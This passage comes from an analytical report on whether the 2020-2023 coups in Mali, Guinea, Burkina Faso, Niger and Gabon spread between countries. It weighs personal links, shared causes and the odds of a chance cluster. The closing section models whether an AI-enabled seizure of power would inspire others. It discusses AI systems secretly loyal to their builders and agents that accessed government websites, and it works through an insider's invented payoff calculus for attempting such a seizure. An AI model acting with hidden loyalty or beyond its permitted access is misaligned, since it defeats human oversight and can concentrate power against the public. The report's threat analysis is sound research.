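Even if Guinea's coup influenced Damiba, it may have had little effect on the mutiny of 23 January. The soldiers who mutinied had urgent reasons to be angry with Kaboré's government, and most had presumably never met Doumbouya. Doumbouya's example might have made his classmate Damiba readier to take advantage of the mutiny, but Damiba's new command in the capital also gave him the means to do so.

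### Did the coup leaders meet at military exercises?

Some reports suggest that the coup leaders got to know each other through Flintlock, an annual exercise that American special operations forces hold with African and allied troops. The table compares what is known about Goïta, Doumbouya and Damiba.

| Leaders | Possible contact before the later coup | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Goïta and Doumbouya | Flintlock, 2019 | Both attended, but evidence that they became friends is weak |
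| Doumbouya and Damiba | École militaire, Paris | They studied together, but no contact between their coups is known |
| Goïta and Damiba | None shown | The exercises they are known to have attended were in different years |

The Intercept's *AFRICOM Chief to Congress We Share Core Values With Coup Leaders* (2023) places both Goïta and Doumbouya at the Flintlock military exercise in 2019, where Doumbouya commanded a Guinean unit. Four days after Guinea's coup, Africa Confidential mentioned reports that Doumbouya "may have got to know" Goïta at a Flintlock exercise. Qui est qui Guinée's online biography, *Mamadi Doumbouya*, says more confidently that they became friends there in February 2019. But the biography was written after both men had become famous, when it was easy to see significance in an earlier meeting.

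Attendance alone is weak evidence that Doumbouya copied Goïta. AFRICOM's *More than 30 nations kick off Flintlock 2019 in Burkina Faso, Mauritania* (2019) shows how many countries took part, and the exercise was meant for officers like these two. Suppose that half of the region's special forces commanders who didn't later copy Goïta attended. Even if every commander who did copy him was there, learning that Doumbouya attended would at most double the odds that he was copying Goïta.

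The exercise also took place 18 months before Mali's coup, so Goïta could not have told Doumbouya there how the coup went. It matters more whether the two men kept in touch after August 2020.

Damiba, Goïta and Doumbouya all took part in Flintlock exercises, but there is little support for the claim that they met there. Damiba attended in 2010 and 2020, according to The Intercept, which does not place Goïta or Doumbouya at either exercise. Doumbouya is very unlikely to have represented Guinea in 2010, because he did not return there from France until 2011.

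Foreign training could still have contributed to several coups even if the officers didn't influence each other. *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations* argues that extensive assistance can shift power from civilians to soldiers, and from some units to others, although it does not claim that assistance directly causes coups. Such a shift in several countries at once would be a common shock. Singh is sceptical, and reports that studies of all American training abroad have found no link between the amount of training and the risk of a coup attempt. American programmes taught 2.4 million foreign soldiers between 1999 and 2016, so it isn't surprising that a few later took part in coups.

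### Niger, July 2023

The presidential guard blockaded the palace in Niamey on 26 July 2023 and captured President Bazoum. After hours of closed-door talks, military commanders announced the coup on television. Two days later the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, declared himself the country's leader.

*Crisis of Trust and Military Takeovers in West Africa* (Monari, 2025) cites experts who say that Bazoum's plan to remove Tchiani from his post triggered the coup in Niger. Tchiani gave broader reasons, including worsening security and poor economic and social governance. Abdoulaye also thinks the coup came fairly directly from a conspiracy, though he adds that many people resented Bazoum because they believed his 2021 election had been fraudulent. International observers had judged that election broadly credible.

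In March 2021, two days before Bazoum's inauguration, an air force unit tried to seize the presidential palace, and the government praised the guard for helping to stop it. By July 2023, two of Niger's neighbours, Mali and Burkina Faso, had juntas led by the men who still rule them. If Tchiani was also about to lose his job, both his situation and the region had changed since 2021, so comparing the two years can't show which change mattered more.

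A plotter who faced dismissal may still have been influenced by a coup abroad. In the earlier worked example, the plotter's expected gain from attempting a coup was −5 with no foreign coup and about −1.4 after one success abroad. He waited in both cases because he lost nothing by doing nothing. Now suppose he would lose his post if he did nothing, and that this outcome is worth −3 to him. He then attempts a coup only after the foreign success, because −1.4 is better than −3 but −5 is worse. Neither the threatened dismissal nor the foreign coup would have been enough by itself. But if losing his post were worth −10 to him, he would attempt a coup whatever happened abroad.

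According to Arab News' *Africa's coup crisis*, Mali and Burkina Faso warned other governments against intervening in Niger only after the coup, and the three juntas signed their security pact on 16 September. This does not show that Mali or Burkina Faso helped Tchiani seize power or promised him anything beforehand. Both had an interest in protecting a neighbouring junta once it existed, because an army that invaded Niger to restore an elected president might have threatened them next.

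Tchiani may have counted on support from other juntas, but their actions after the coup can't show what he expected. Monari doesn't examine the plotters' earlier dealings with foreign officers, so better evidence may still emerge. For now, the only evidence of foreign influence on the decision to overthrow Bazoum is the coup's timing.

### Gabon, August 2023

In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the presidential guard, took power just after the authorities declared President Ali Bongo the winner of a disputed election. The officers objected to the election and annulled it. Bongo had inherited power from his father, and the two had ruled for more than half a century.

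Niger's coup could have influenced whether officers in Gabon acted, but the 35-day gap between the two coups is poor evidence that it did. The election calendar determined when Gabon's authorities would announce a winner, and that was an obvious moment for officers to act if they wanted to present the coup as a response to fraud. A coup after the election would probably have come at about the same time even if Niger's had never happened.

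Gabonese officers had also tried to seize power in January 2019, before the wave began. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, some observers suspected that the tolerant response to a coup in distant Zimbabwe more than a year earlier had encouraged them. The failed attempt shows that some soldiers in Gabon were willing to move against Bongo long before Bazoum was overthrown in Niger.

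Abdoulaye points out that Gabon's situation was very similar to that of Togo, where a son had also succeeded his father as president. If nearby coups were the main danger to such a dynasty, Togo should have been more at risk than Gabon, because it borders Burkina Faso, which had two coups in 2022. Yet Togo had no successful coup during the wave. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one country and Togo's president may have been better protected.

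The Sahel's juntas may also have helped Gabon's. Abdoulaye argues that France was lenient with the new rulers of Guinea and Gabon because it feared that they might follow those in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in turning against it. If so, the earlier coups reduced the penalties for the later ones. Oligui Nguema could have foreseen this, but there is no evidence that he did. Only timing links Gabon's coup to Niger's. Neither Abdoulaye nor the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports any contact between Oligui Nguema's group and Niger's plotters before the coup, although neither set out to look for it.

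### The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso

In both countries, the second coup clearly grew out of the first. In *Contagious Coups in Africa*, Wilén (2024) emphasises how contagious coups are within states and finds "coups within coups" in at least three, compared with the two covered here. This is part of her argument about the long imbalance between soldiers and civilians in the countries concerned. She also stresses the armed forces' central role in those states and the rivalry between global powers.

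Mali is the simplest case. The first coup gave Goïta most of the power he needed for the second, so he didn't need a foreign example. As vice president after the first coup, he was formally responsible for defence and security, and he had picked the members of the interim parliament. By November 2020, officers held 13 of the country's 20 governorships. Two former junta members, defence minister Camara and security minister Colonel Modibo Koné, lost their cabinet posts in May 2021. Goïta said the transition agreement required that he be consulted, and complained that nobody had done so. After he took over, Camara soon got his ministry back.

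Burkina Faso's second coup was a revolt against the first junta's record. Damiba had promised to defeat the jihadists, but about 620 attacks killed 567 people in his first 100 days in power. By September 2022 the government controlled only about 60 percent of the country. On 26 September jihadists attacked a supply convoy and killed at least 27 soldiers and 10 civilians. Four days later soldiers under Captain Ibrahim Traoré, 34, overthrew Damiba. Traoré complained that soldiers were "dying like flies" while their commanders never changed their methods.

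Mali may have influenced Traoré's coup against Damiba, but more through its policy than by suggesting the idea of a coup. An anonymous junta member said that Damiba had rejected advice from Traoré and others to work with more foreign partners, especially Russia. Mali's junta had already turned to Russia. If Damiba's refusal helped bring him down, Mali's choice of partner may have contributed to the coup. Losses at the front were probably more important, and Traoré had seen the war himself, including while fighting in Mali.

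There is also weak evidence that coups recur within countries. Two of the seven countries in the wave, or 29 percent, had another successful coup within a year of their first. From 2020 to 2023, an African country that had not yet had a successful coup in this wave had about a 3.5 percent chance of one each year. The first rate is more than eight times the second, but the seven countries may have been at unusually high risk from the start. If each had a 10 percent yearly risk regardless of its first coup, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that at least two of the seven would have another within a year.

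The events are better evidence than the percentages. In Mali the same officer led both coups, and in Burkina Faso the second leader overthrew the first in a dispute about how to fight the war used to justify the first coup. Wilén's emphasis on contagion within states therefore fits these cases much better than the idea of spread between countries, although this report does not count influence within a country as contagion.

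### What juntas learned from each other afterwards

There is better evidence that officers copied each other once they were in power. Abdoulaye explains that an officer who seized power in West Africa used to be expected to serve as interim head of state while civilians organised a return to elected government. Mali's officers began that way, but after May 2021 the army ruled through decrees and an unelected legislature. Abdoulaye argues that Traoré and then Niger's junta followed Mali's model, while Guinea's and Gabon's rulers stayed closer to the older one but interfered more in the transition.

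Later events broadly support him. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all extended their military leaders' mandates in 2025 without holding elections, according to International IDEA's *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* (2026), while Guinea and Gabon held elections that year. The three Sahelian juntas also faced similar problems, including a war that made nationwide elections difficult, so they might have made some of the same choices without copying each other.

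The countries' leaders talked to each other. In October 2021 Guinea's foreign minister said that the whole world would respect Guinea and Mali if they worked together, according to Financial Afrik's *Mali-Guinée, le nouvel axe du nationalisme africain* (2021). In September 2022 Damiba visited Goïta in Bamako. AFP's *Mali agrees to strengthen military ties with Burkina* (2022) describes the visit as Damiba's first foreign trip since seizing power. Africanews' *Mali hosts Burkina Faso military leader to discuss bilateral cooperation* (2022) reports that he said he had come partly to discuss the challenges facing both countries' transitions. Both men had been in power for months by then, so the visit is not evidence that Goïta influenced Damiba's coup, and it did not prevent Traoré from overthrowing Damiba four weeks later.

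Some writers go from describing this kind of cooperation to making claims about what caused the coups. The Egmont Institute's *Three Factors are Behind the Recent Wave of Coups in Africa* states that coup leaders "watched and learnt from each other, and at times even collaborated", and that this improved plotters' chances. The summary doesn't identify any collaboration before a coup. Ben Hammou, in ICIR's *Coups in west Africa have four things in common*, also argues that the juntas learned from each other how to entrench themselves and resist foreign pressure. His evidence that the coups themselves spread is the short gaps between those in Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso. He accepts that each had its own trigger but thinks the timing "suggests more than coincidence".

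By July 2023, officers in Niger had seen Goïta stay in office for more than two years after his second coup. To show that this influenced them, researchers would need evidence of what Tchiani and his allies thought before 26 July, such as private messages or testimony from someone who helped plan the coup.

The table lists the best evidence for each coup. For the second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, it covers only links with other countries.

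| Coup | Highest grade of evidence | Strongest evidence for a link abroad | Strongest evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | None | No earlier coup in the wave; the reported training in Russia would not be contagion | Mass protests and a mutiny at the same camp as in 2012 |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Personal contact, probable | Doumbouya and Goïta both attended Flintlock in 2019 | The government was sidelining Doumbouya's unit |
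| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Personal contact | Damiba had studied with Doumbouya | The mutineers' demands were about the war at home |
| Niger, July 2023 | Timing only | Two neighbouring countries already had juntas | Tchiani reportedly faced dismissal |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Timing only | Niger's coup came 35 days earlier | The election result explains the date |
| Mali, May 2021 (second coup) | None | No foreign link shown | Goïta was reacting to the removal of his allies |
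| Burkina Faso, September 2022 (second coup) | Timing only | Mali's junta had turned to Russia, as Traoré reportedly wanted to do | Heavy losses in the days and months before the coup |

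## Shared causes of the coups and the odds of a chance cluster

Officers in several countries can seize power at about the same time because they face similar conditions, even if they pay no attention to one another. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh argues that this is what happened, and that countries already prone to coups simply had them in the same period. There is strong evidence that these countries shared a high risk of coups, but it is less clear that the coups coincided by chance.

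### Countries already prone to coups

Singh names three conditions that made these countries vulnerable to coups: a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and a government between an established democracy and a dictatorship with an effective police state. The eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were all in the poorest fifth of the world. All except Chad and Myanmar had also experienced another attempt in the previous ten years.

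Such a list is weak evidence unless countries without coups look different, and Chin and Kirkpatrick found that they do. African countries that had a coup attempt between 2020 and 2022 had gone an average of seven years since their last one, compared with 27 years for other African countries. Worldwide, 33 countries had an attempt in the 15 years before 2020, and seven of them (21 percent) had another by the end of 2022. Only two of the 162 other countries (about 1 percent) had an attempt in that period, Myanmar and São Tomé and Príncipe. The African countries with recent coups had an average income of about $2,750 per person, roughly half that of the rest of the continent.

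Singh wrote before the coups in Niger and Gabon and before Burkina Faso's second coup. He expected the seven African countries in his group to become even more vulnerable. Africa has since had five successful coups, three of them in those seven countries: Burkina Faso in 2022, Niger in 2023 and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. That is a good result for a forecast covering seven of the continent's 54 countries.

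Gabon fits less well. Before 2023, no coup there had lasted. France reversed one in 1964, and an attempt by soldiers in 2019 failed. Gabon also exports oil and is much richer than the other countries in the wave. Chin and Kirkpatrick found no coup attempts from 2020 to 2022 in any country with an income above $6,000 per person, and Gabon was above that line when its officers overthrew Bongo.

A broader set of conditions does identify Gabon as high-risk. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) trained a computer model on 55 economic, political and security measures for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. They then ranked countries by average predicted risk for 2020 to 2022. Nine of the ten countries that had coups or failed attempts in the recent wave, including Niger and Gabon, were among the 25 at highest risk.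 The exception was Myanmar. The main risk factors in the model differed for the last two coups of the wave. They were conflict and instability in Niger, and inequality, weak democracy and poor governance in Gabon.

The ranking makes the model look slightly better than it was. Its predictions for 2021 and 2022 used data from the year before, which already included some of the wave's coups. Its predictors also included coups in neighbouring countries, an important reason for Niger's high score, so the model's success is not evidence for domestic causes alone. Sixteen of the 25 countries at highest risk had no coup attempt. The model is much better at identifying where coups may happen than when.

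Regime type is the weakest of Singh's three conditions. He describes elections in the eight countries as ranging from very fair in Burkina Faso to a total sham in Chad, and a category that includes both can't explain much. He also notes that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed all eight as "Partly Free" or "Not Free", but more than half of the world's countries fall into those categories. Harsch (2025), in *African Coups and the Limits of Electoralism*, argues more specifically that African democracies are weak because of the limited and outward-looking states they inherited, and that this weakness made coups easier. This could apply to Guinea and Gabon, where officers overthrew presidents who had just won disputed elections or had rewritten the constitution to stay in office. But Chin and Kirkpatrick point out that democracy has been weakening all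 over the world, so coups should have been much more widespread if this were the main cause.

### War in the Sahel

Insurgency is the most obvious shared cause of the coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Thurston's OECD paper *Military Coups, Jihadism and Insecurity in the Central Sahel* (2024) tracks deaths from battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in the three countries. Most of the figures below can be worked out from its totals and percentages.

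| Coup | Deaths before the rise | Deaths in the last full year before the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | About 310 in 2016 | About 1,860 in 2019 |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | 300 in 2018 | About 2,360 in 2021 |
| Niger, July 2023 | – | About 1,100 a year on average from 2019 to 2023 |
| Guinea, September 2021 | No jihadist insurgency | No jihadist insurgency |
| Gabon, August 2023 | No jihadist insurgency | No jihadist insurgency |

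In the three years shown, deaths rose about sixfold in Mali and eightfold in Burkina Faso. The war had spread from Mali to Burkina Faso, where both the rise in deaths and the coup came later. The spread of the war could therefore explain why Burkina Faso's coup followed Mali's, even if the officers in Burkina Faso had learned nothing from the coup in Mali.

Insecurity explains the coup in Niger less well. Niger's death toll was far lower, and Thurston finds that violence fluctuated during Bazoum's presidency, when some observers thought the country was making tentative progress towards peace. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that violence in Niger was getting worse, but their finding concerns the period before the failed coup attempt of March 2021. The junta that took power in 2023 blamed insecurity for its coup, but it would probably have done so whatever the trend in violence.

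Singh rejects insurgency as a cause. He argues that if it drove coups, the Sahel should have had many attempts in 2015, when the violence peaked and killed at least 10,000 people. The region had only one attempt from 2015 until the Mali coup, a failed one in Burkina Faso that had nothing to do with insurgents.

Singh's figure for 2015 can't be right for these three countries. Thurston's totals imply fewer than 8,000 deaths in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger combined from 2012 to 2018. Burkina Faso had fewer than 100 a year until 2017. Singh's source, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Surge in Militant Islamist Violence in the Sahel Dominates Africa’s Fight* (2022), describes an "uninterrupted escalation" in the Sahel since 2015, which is inconsistent with a peak that year. The peak was in the figures for the whole of Africa, when the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram was at its height,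 according to a summary of the centre's later work in News Public Trust's *Fatalities From Militant Islamist Violence In Africa Surge By Nearly 50 Percent*. Niger did have a peak in 2015, but it was in the south-east, where Boko Haram was fighting, not in the west near Mali.

Mali and Burkina Faso had much less violence in the quiet years, so those years are not evidence against insurgency as a cause. Chin and Kirkpatrick add that a war need not lead to a coup immediately. The longer it goes on and the more it threatens the state, the more reason soldiers have to install a leader who might fight it better.

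Singh is more convincing when he says that insurgency doesn't explain the wave as a whole. He notes that the officers who took power in Chad, Mali and Sudan in 2021 already belonged to the ruling group and wanted to protect their position. But the twelve months he covers exclude Mali's first coup and Burkina Faso's second, both of which came amid anger over the war. Insurgency is a convincing partial cause of those two coups and of Burkina Faso's first, and a possible partial cause of Niger's. It played no part in the coups in Guinea and Gabon.

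### Western military training

Many of the coup leaders had trained with Western forces, but researchers disagree on whether such training raises the risk of a coup. In 2017 Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverly found that coups were more likely in countries whose officers had attended two large American education programmes. The later studies that Singh relies on covered a wider range of American training and found no such link.

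*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) blames the kind of military assistance more than the amount. It argues that the United States and its partners have built up fast, well-equipped special units while neglecting defence ministries, promotion systems and civilian oversight. These units suffer the heaviest losses and win the most prestige, and their soldiers may come to see themselves as the state's real protectors. The coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger all involved elite units of some sort.

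This is plausible, but the article covers only countries where elite units attempted coups. Officers who command the best troops are well placed to seize power whether or not foreigners trained them. A proper test would also include special units that received the same help and stayed loyal. American support for these forces had been under way for more than a decade, so by itself it doesn't explain the timing of the coups.

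### Why the coups came when they did

Poverty has the same problem. Coup history can help explain why Mali and Burkina Faso had second coups soon after their first, but not why the wave began. If a recent coup makes another more likely, a long quiet period should make coups less likely. Africa had just had its quietest years since independence, so on this theory its risk in 2020 should have been unusually low.

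*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by four students at the London School of Economics, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It found that rapid changes in a country's conditions predicted coups better than the long-run level of those conditions. Poverty was a weak predictor except in countries between democracy and dictatorship.

The pandemic was a rapid change, and in 2020 it brought Africa's worst recession in half a century. Cebotari and colleagues find that growth is usually more than one percentage point lower in the year before a coup than in calmer times, and two points lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Africa had only one coup attempt in 2020, which needs no special explanation. The jump came in 2021, the year after the recession, which fits that pattern. Powell told Axios that he thought the pandemic had played a role by straining resources.

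However, Chin and Kirkpatrick found little sign that COVID-19 or anger at governments' handling of it directly set off any of the coups. In Mali, lockdowns and unemployment added to the protesters' complaints, but the dispute that brought down Keïta started with an election. The recession also affected the whole world, while the coups were almost all in Africa. According to Cebotari and colleagues, an economic shock raises the risk of a coup much more in countries that are already poor, unequal or badly governed. That would explain why rich countries avoided coups, but not why most poor countries in Asia and Latin America did too. Cebotari and colleagues also concede that many African economies came through the pandemic fairly well.

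The war in Ukraine pushed up food and energy prices, but it came too late to start the wave. Six of the nine coups had already happened when Russia invaded in February 2022. The norm against coups eroded too gradually to explain the timing. Several of these pressures may have combined in 2021, as Cebotari and colleagues suggest, but no single one explains both the timing of the coups and their concentration in Africa.

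### Could it have been chance?

Perhaps nothing changed in 2021 and the coups just happened to fall close together. Singh counts six successful coups worldwide in twelve months, five in Africa and one in Myanmar, against an average of two a year from 2015 to 2020. If coups are independent and the average stays at two, the Poisson formula gives the chance of six or more in a year:

P(6 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 1.7%

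Any one year has only about a 1.7 percent chance of six or more coups, but people would have noticed such a cluster whenever it happened. Over ten separate years, the chance of at least one such year is 1 − 0.983¹⁰, or about 16 percent.

Even this is too low for Singh's cluster, because his twelve months don't match a calendar year. They run from Myanmar's coup on 1 February 2021 to Burkina Faso's the following January, so the cluster determined the dates. If the twelve months can start on any day in a ten-year period, the chance of finding six or more coups rises to about 39 percent.

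The answer also depends heavily on the average. Two a year is too high for 2015 to 2020. No year in that period had more than two successful coups, according to Axios. Zimbabwe's in November 2017 was the first anywhere in three years, according to the Pew Research Center (2017), and there were none in 2018, The Conversation reports. That makes at most five in six years, or about 0.8 a year. Singh's slightly broader definition of a coup may explain part of the difference. But the years just before a wave tend to look quiet, so they are a poor guide to the normal rate. Chin and Kirkpatrick's figures give 59 successful coups from 1990 to 2019, or almost two a year, and 27 from 2002 to 2019, or 1.5 a year.

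| Average per year | Where the average comes from | Six or more in a given year | In at least one of ten calendar years | In any twelve months over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Singh's figure, and the record for 1990–2019 | 1.7% | 15% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 2002–2019 | 0.4% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.8 | The most the counts for 2015–2020 allow | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

With an average of two, a cluster like this is not very surprising. An average of 1.5 is probably the fairest because it reflects this century's lower rate without relying only on its quietest years. With that average, chance is a possible explanation but not a very good one.

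The coups also continued after Singh's twelve months. There were ten successful coups worldwide from August 2020 to August 2023, again including Myanmar's. The chance of at least that many in just over three years is about 9 percent if coups average two a year, and 2 percent if they average 1.5. These figures are somewhat too low because the period starts and ends with a coup, but they make it harder to believe that the risk never changed.

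The calculation tests only whether coups were independent and their risk was constant, so it isn't evidence for contagion in particular. If a common shock had raised the average to five coups a year, there would be a 38 percent chance of six or more in a given year, even if no coup affected any other. Contagion could produce the same number, so a count of coups can't show which process was at work, as was also true of Li and Thompson's yearly totals.

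### Neighbours that had no coup

If the coups were contagious, they should have raised the risk of a coup in the other countries bordering Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. The table compares Niger with four of these neighbours by the number of coups in the countries bordering each, up to the day before Niger's coup.

| Country | Successful coups in bordering countries since August 2020 | Last successful coup before 2020 | Result by the end of 2023 |
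|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 5 | 2010 | Coup in July 2023 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 5 | 1999 | No coup |
| Benin | 2 | 1972 | No coup |
| Togo | 2 | 2005, if the army's choice of a dead president's son counts | No coup |
| Mauritania | 2 | 2008 | No coup |

The most useful comparison is between Côte d'Ivoire and Niger. Each had five successful coups next door, but only Niger had one of its own. Niger was poorer, had had a coup more recently and was fighting jihadists on two fronts. In early 2024 Thurston wrote that full insurgencies had not yet taken hold in Côte d'Ivoire, Benin, Togo or Ghana. Coups next door were not enough to bring down a government, and the two countries differ in the ways that Singh's explanation and the insurgency explanation would predict.

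Mauritania is harder for Singh to explain. It is poor, borders Mali and had coups in 2005 and 2008, but according to Cebotari and colleagues, it is the only country in the Sahel, narrowly defined, that had no coup attempt in the wave. It also did not have the rise in jihadist violence that Mali and Burkina Faso suffered, so its case fits the insurgency explanation better.

Members of Benin's special forces attempted a coup in December 2025, after conditions in the country had changed. Jihadists began pushing south from Burkina Faso in 2019 and became more active from 2021. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes describe deadly attacks in the north in early 2025 and growing frustration among the soldiers posted there. In October the electoral commission disqualified the main opposition candidate for president, and in November parliament lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. Burkina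 Faso and Niger had already been under military rule for more than two years without any coup attempt in Benin, which suggests that the changes at home mattered more than the neighbours' example. But the survival of the neighbouring juntas might also have encouraged officers with new grievances.

The lack of coups in Togo, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire during the wave is only weak evidence against contagion. If each country had a 4 percent chance of a successful coup every year, about the average for African countries from 2020 to 2023, there would be a 69 percent chance that all three went three years without one. If coups in neighboring countries had doubled the annual risk to 8 percent, that chance would still be 47 percent. Their governments may also have taken precautions that reduced the risk.

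## Whether one seizure of power through AI would encourage others

The coups of 2020 to 2023 all needed willing soldiers. Advanced AI might let a much smaller group take control of a state, such as the leaders of an AI company or a few officials with privileged access to its systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought. Others have since written about the subject, but nobody appears to have examined whether one such seizure would make another more likely. No such seizure has ever happened, so any answer has to be inferred from ordinary coups, which are a poor comparison in several ways.

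### What such a seizure would be

Davidson and his co-authors note that people who want to seize power have always needed help from others, who could refuse. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, those refusals matter less. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems secretly loyal to whoever built them, and a few people having sole access to systems far better than anyone else's. Davidson's 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, begins with how people stage coups without AI.

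*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, makes the same contrast between a coup with many conspirators and one that a small group carries out with AI. It adds that a company could gain power over a government without planning to, if the government came to depend on the company's AI for critical strategic work.

Many seizures of power through AI would fall outside the usual definition of a coup. Company executives don't belong to the state elite, a takeover that nobody notices isn't overt, and a president who uses AI to escape legal limits is carrying out a self-coup. Excluding self-coups matters because a head of government may be more likely than a company executive to seize power this way. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a Forethought newsletter post by nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling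 humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures come from gut estimates and a simple model that is also based on gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

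### Proof that it can be done

Officers can already learn from hundreds of past coups, so they learn little from one more. But a first seizure of power through AI would show that an untried method could work.

Suppose an insider thinks there is a 90 percent chance that attempts of this kind succeed only 2 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that they succeed half the time. He puts his own chance of success at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8 percent. If a group elsewhere then succeeds, the probability he gives the higher rate rises from 10 to 74 percent, and his estimate of his own chance rises to 37 percent. The officer in the earlier example, who knew of 20 attempts, raised his estimate only from 50 to 52 percent.

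A ruler with obedient machines might expect to stay in power for life, so this example raises B, the value of power in the plotter's formula, from 100 to 300. If S, the penalties after success, stays at 30 and C, the loss from failure, stays at 80, the insider acts when his chance of success is above 23 percent. All these figures are invented.

| What the insider has seen or believes | Chance of success | Expected gain |
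|---|---|---|
| No attempt anywhere | 6.8% | −56 |
| One attempt elsewhere fails | 4.6% | −64 |
| One attempt elsewhere succeeds | 37.3% | +51 |
| One succeeds, but there is an even chance that it tells him nothing about his own prospects | 22.0% | −3 |
| One succeeds, but there is an even chance that the winners would stop him | 18.6% | −15 |

Someone who has considered seizing power through AI but expects to fail will hardly change his mind after seeing another attempt fail. Seeing one succeed could change it completely, unless he doubts that his own situation is similar or fears the people who have already seized power, either of which would be reasonable.

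The doubt about similarity is stronger if seizing a state through AI is very hard, as Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. People operate most of their equipment, which is generally guarded and offline. Steckler also expects the forces to automate slowly, since the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

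His objection concerns AI that has escaped human control, not human plotters. A general in a conspiracy can give orders that troops may obey, so the objection applies better to a company's executives, who command no troops. If a group did seize power in a country that had automated much of its army, insiders elsewhere would learn little about countries whose armies still depend on people.

### Technique

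Miller, Joseph and Ohl's best argument against coup contagion was that officers already know how to use force and so have little to learn from a coup abroad. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody has established a way to seize power with it. Others would have more to learn from a successful seizure, which suggests that contagion would be more likely than with coups.

But knowing the technique would be of little use without the AI system. Almost any colonel has troops, whereas very few people have access to a leading AI model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that insiders or outsiders could also steal one, which would give more people the means. A government that saw how another had fallen could also close the same gap in its own defences. Military coups don't give governments this chance, because everybody has known for decades that plotters head for the palace and the television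 station.

### Penalties

African officers could watch what happened to Goïta and Tchiani, but AI insiders have no such precedents, and existing rules give them little idea of what to expect. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. It concerns how companies police themselves, so overthrowing a government would still be illegal and a plotter who failed would still face prison. But no outside authority is sure to learn of an attempt in time to stop it.

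Penalties after success are a bigger problem. Foreign governments have spared coup leaders whose countries they needed, such as Egypt's, and a state with the world's most capable AI would be even harder to punish. If other governments accepted the new rulers, insiders elsewhere would lower their estimate of these penalties (S), as officers seem to have done. This part of the analogy probably holds, but only for countries too weak to ignore sanctions. A group that controlled a leading power might face no penalties, and a group in a smaller state could then learn little from its example about what to expect.

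Insiders might also learn from how governments treat lesser breaches. Görgen reports that in September OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the US securities regulator. The incident was a loss of control with no sign of a plot, so it is at most weak evidence of how governments would respond to a deliberate attempt.

### Coordination

In an ordinary coup, soldiers join the side they expect to win, and a coup next door might conceivably change what they expect of each other. The central claim of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that AI could make those soldiers unnecessary. If so, this channel for contagion would disappear, because AI systems with a fixed loyalty don't choose sides based on who they expect to win.

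The change would probably be gradual. While armies and companies still depend on people, plotters must persuade some of them to help and the rest to stay quiet. At present, AI company staff seem fairly willing to talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. People who talk to a reporter about unsafe models might well talk about a plot too, though their employers will need them less as AI does more of the work.

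After a successful seizure abroad, such employees might decide that resistance was hopeless, or they might become more willing to report their own bosses. Research on coups does not show which is more likely.

Fear could also spread. In Capozza's model, fear of a purge makes even neutral officers move first. Leaders of an AI company who suspected a rival of planning to shut everyone else out would have a similar reason to act, even if they had never wanted power. A failed attempt, or only a rumour of one, could then raise the risk elsewhere, whereas a failed ordinary coup should lower the risk in other countries.

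### Countermeasures

Governments guard against coups after seeing one nearby, and they would have stronger reasons to do so after an AI-enabled seizure. AI companies already expect a harsh reaction to events far short of a seizure of power. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives have been planning privately for a political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026). Political Wire itself comments that no preparation would then save the companies from being broken up.

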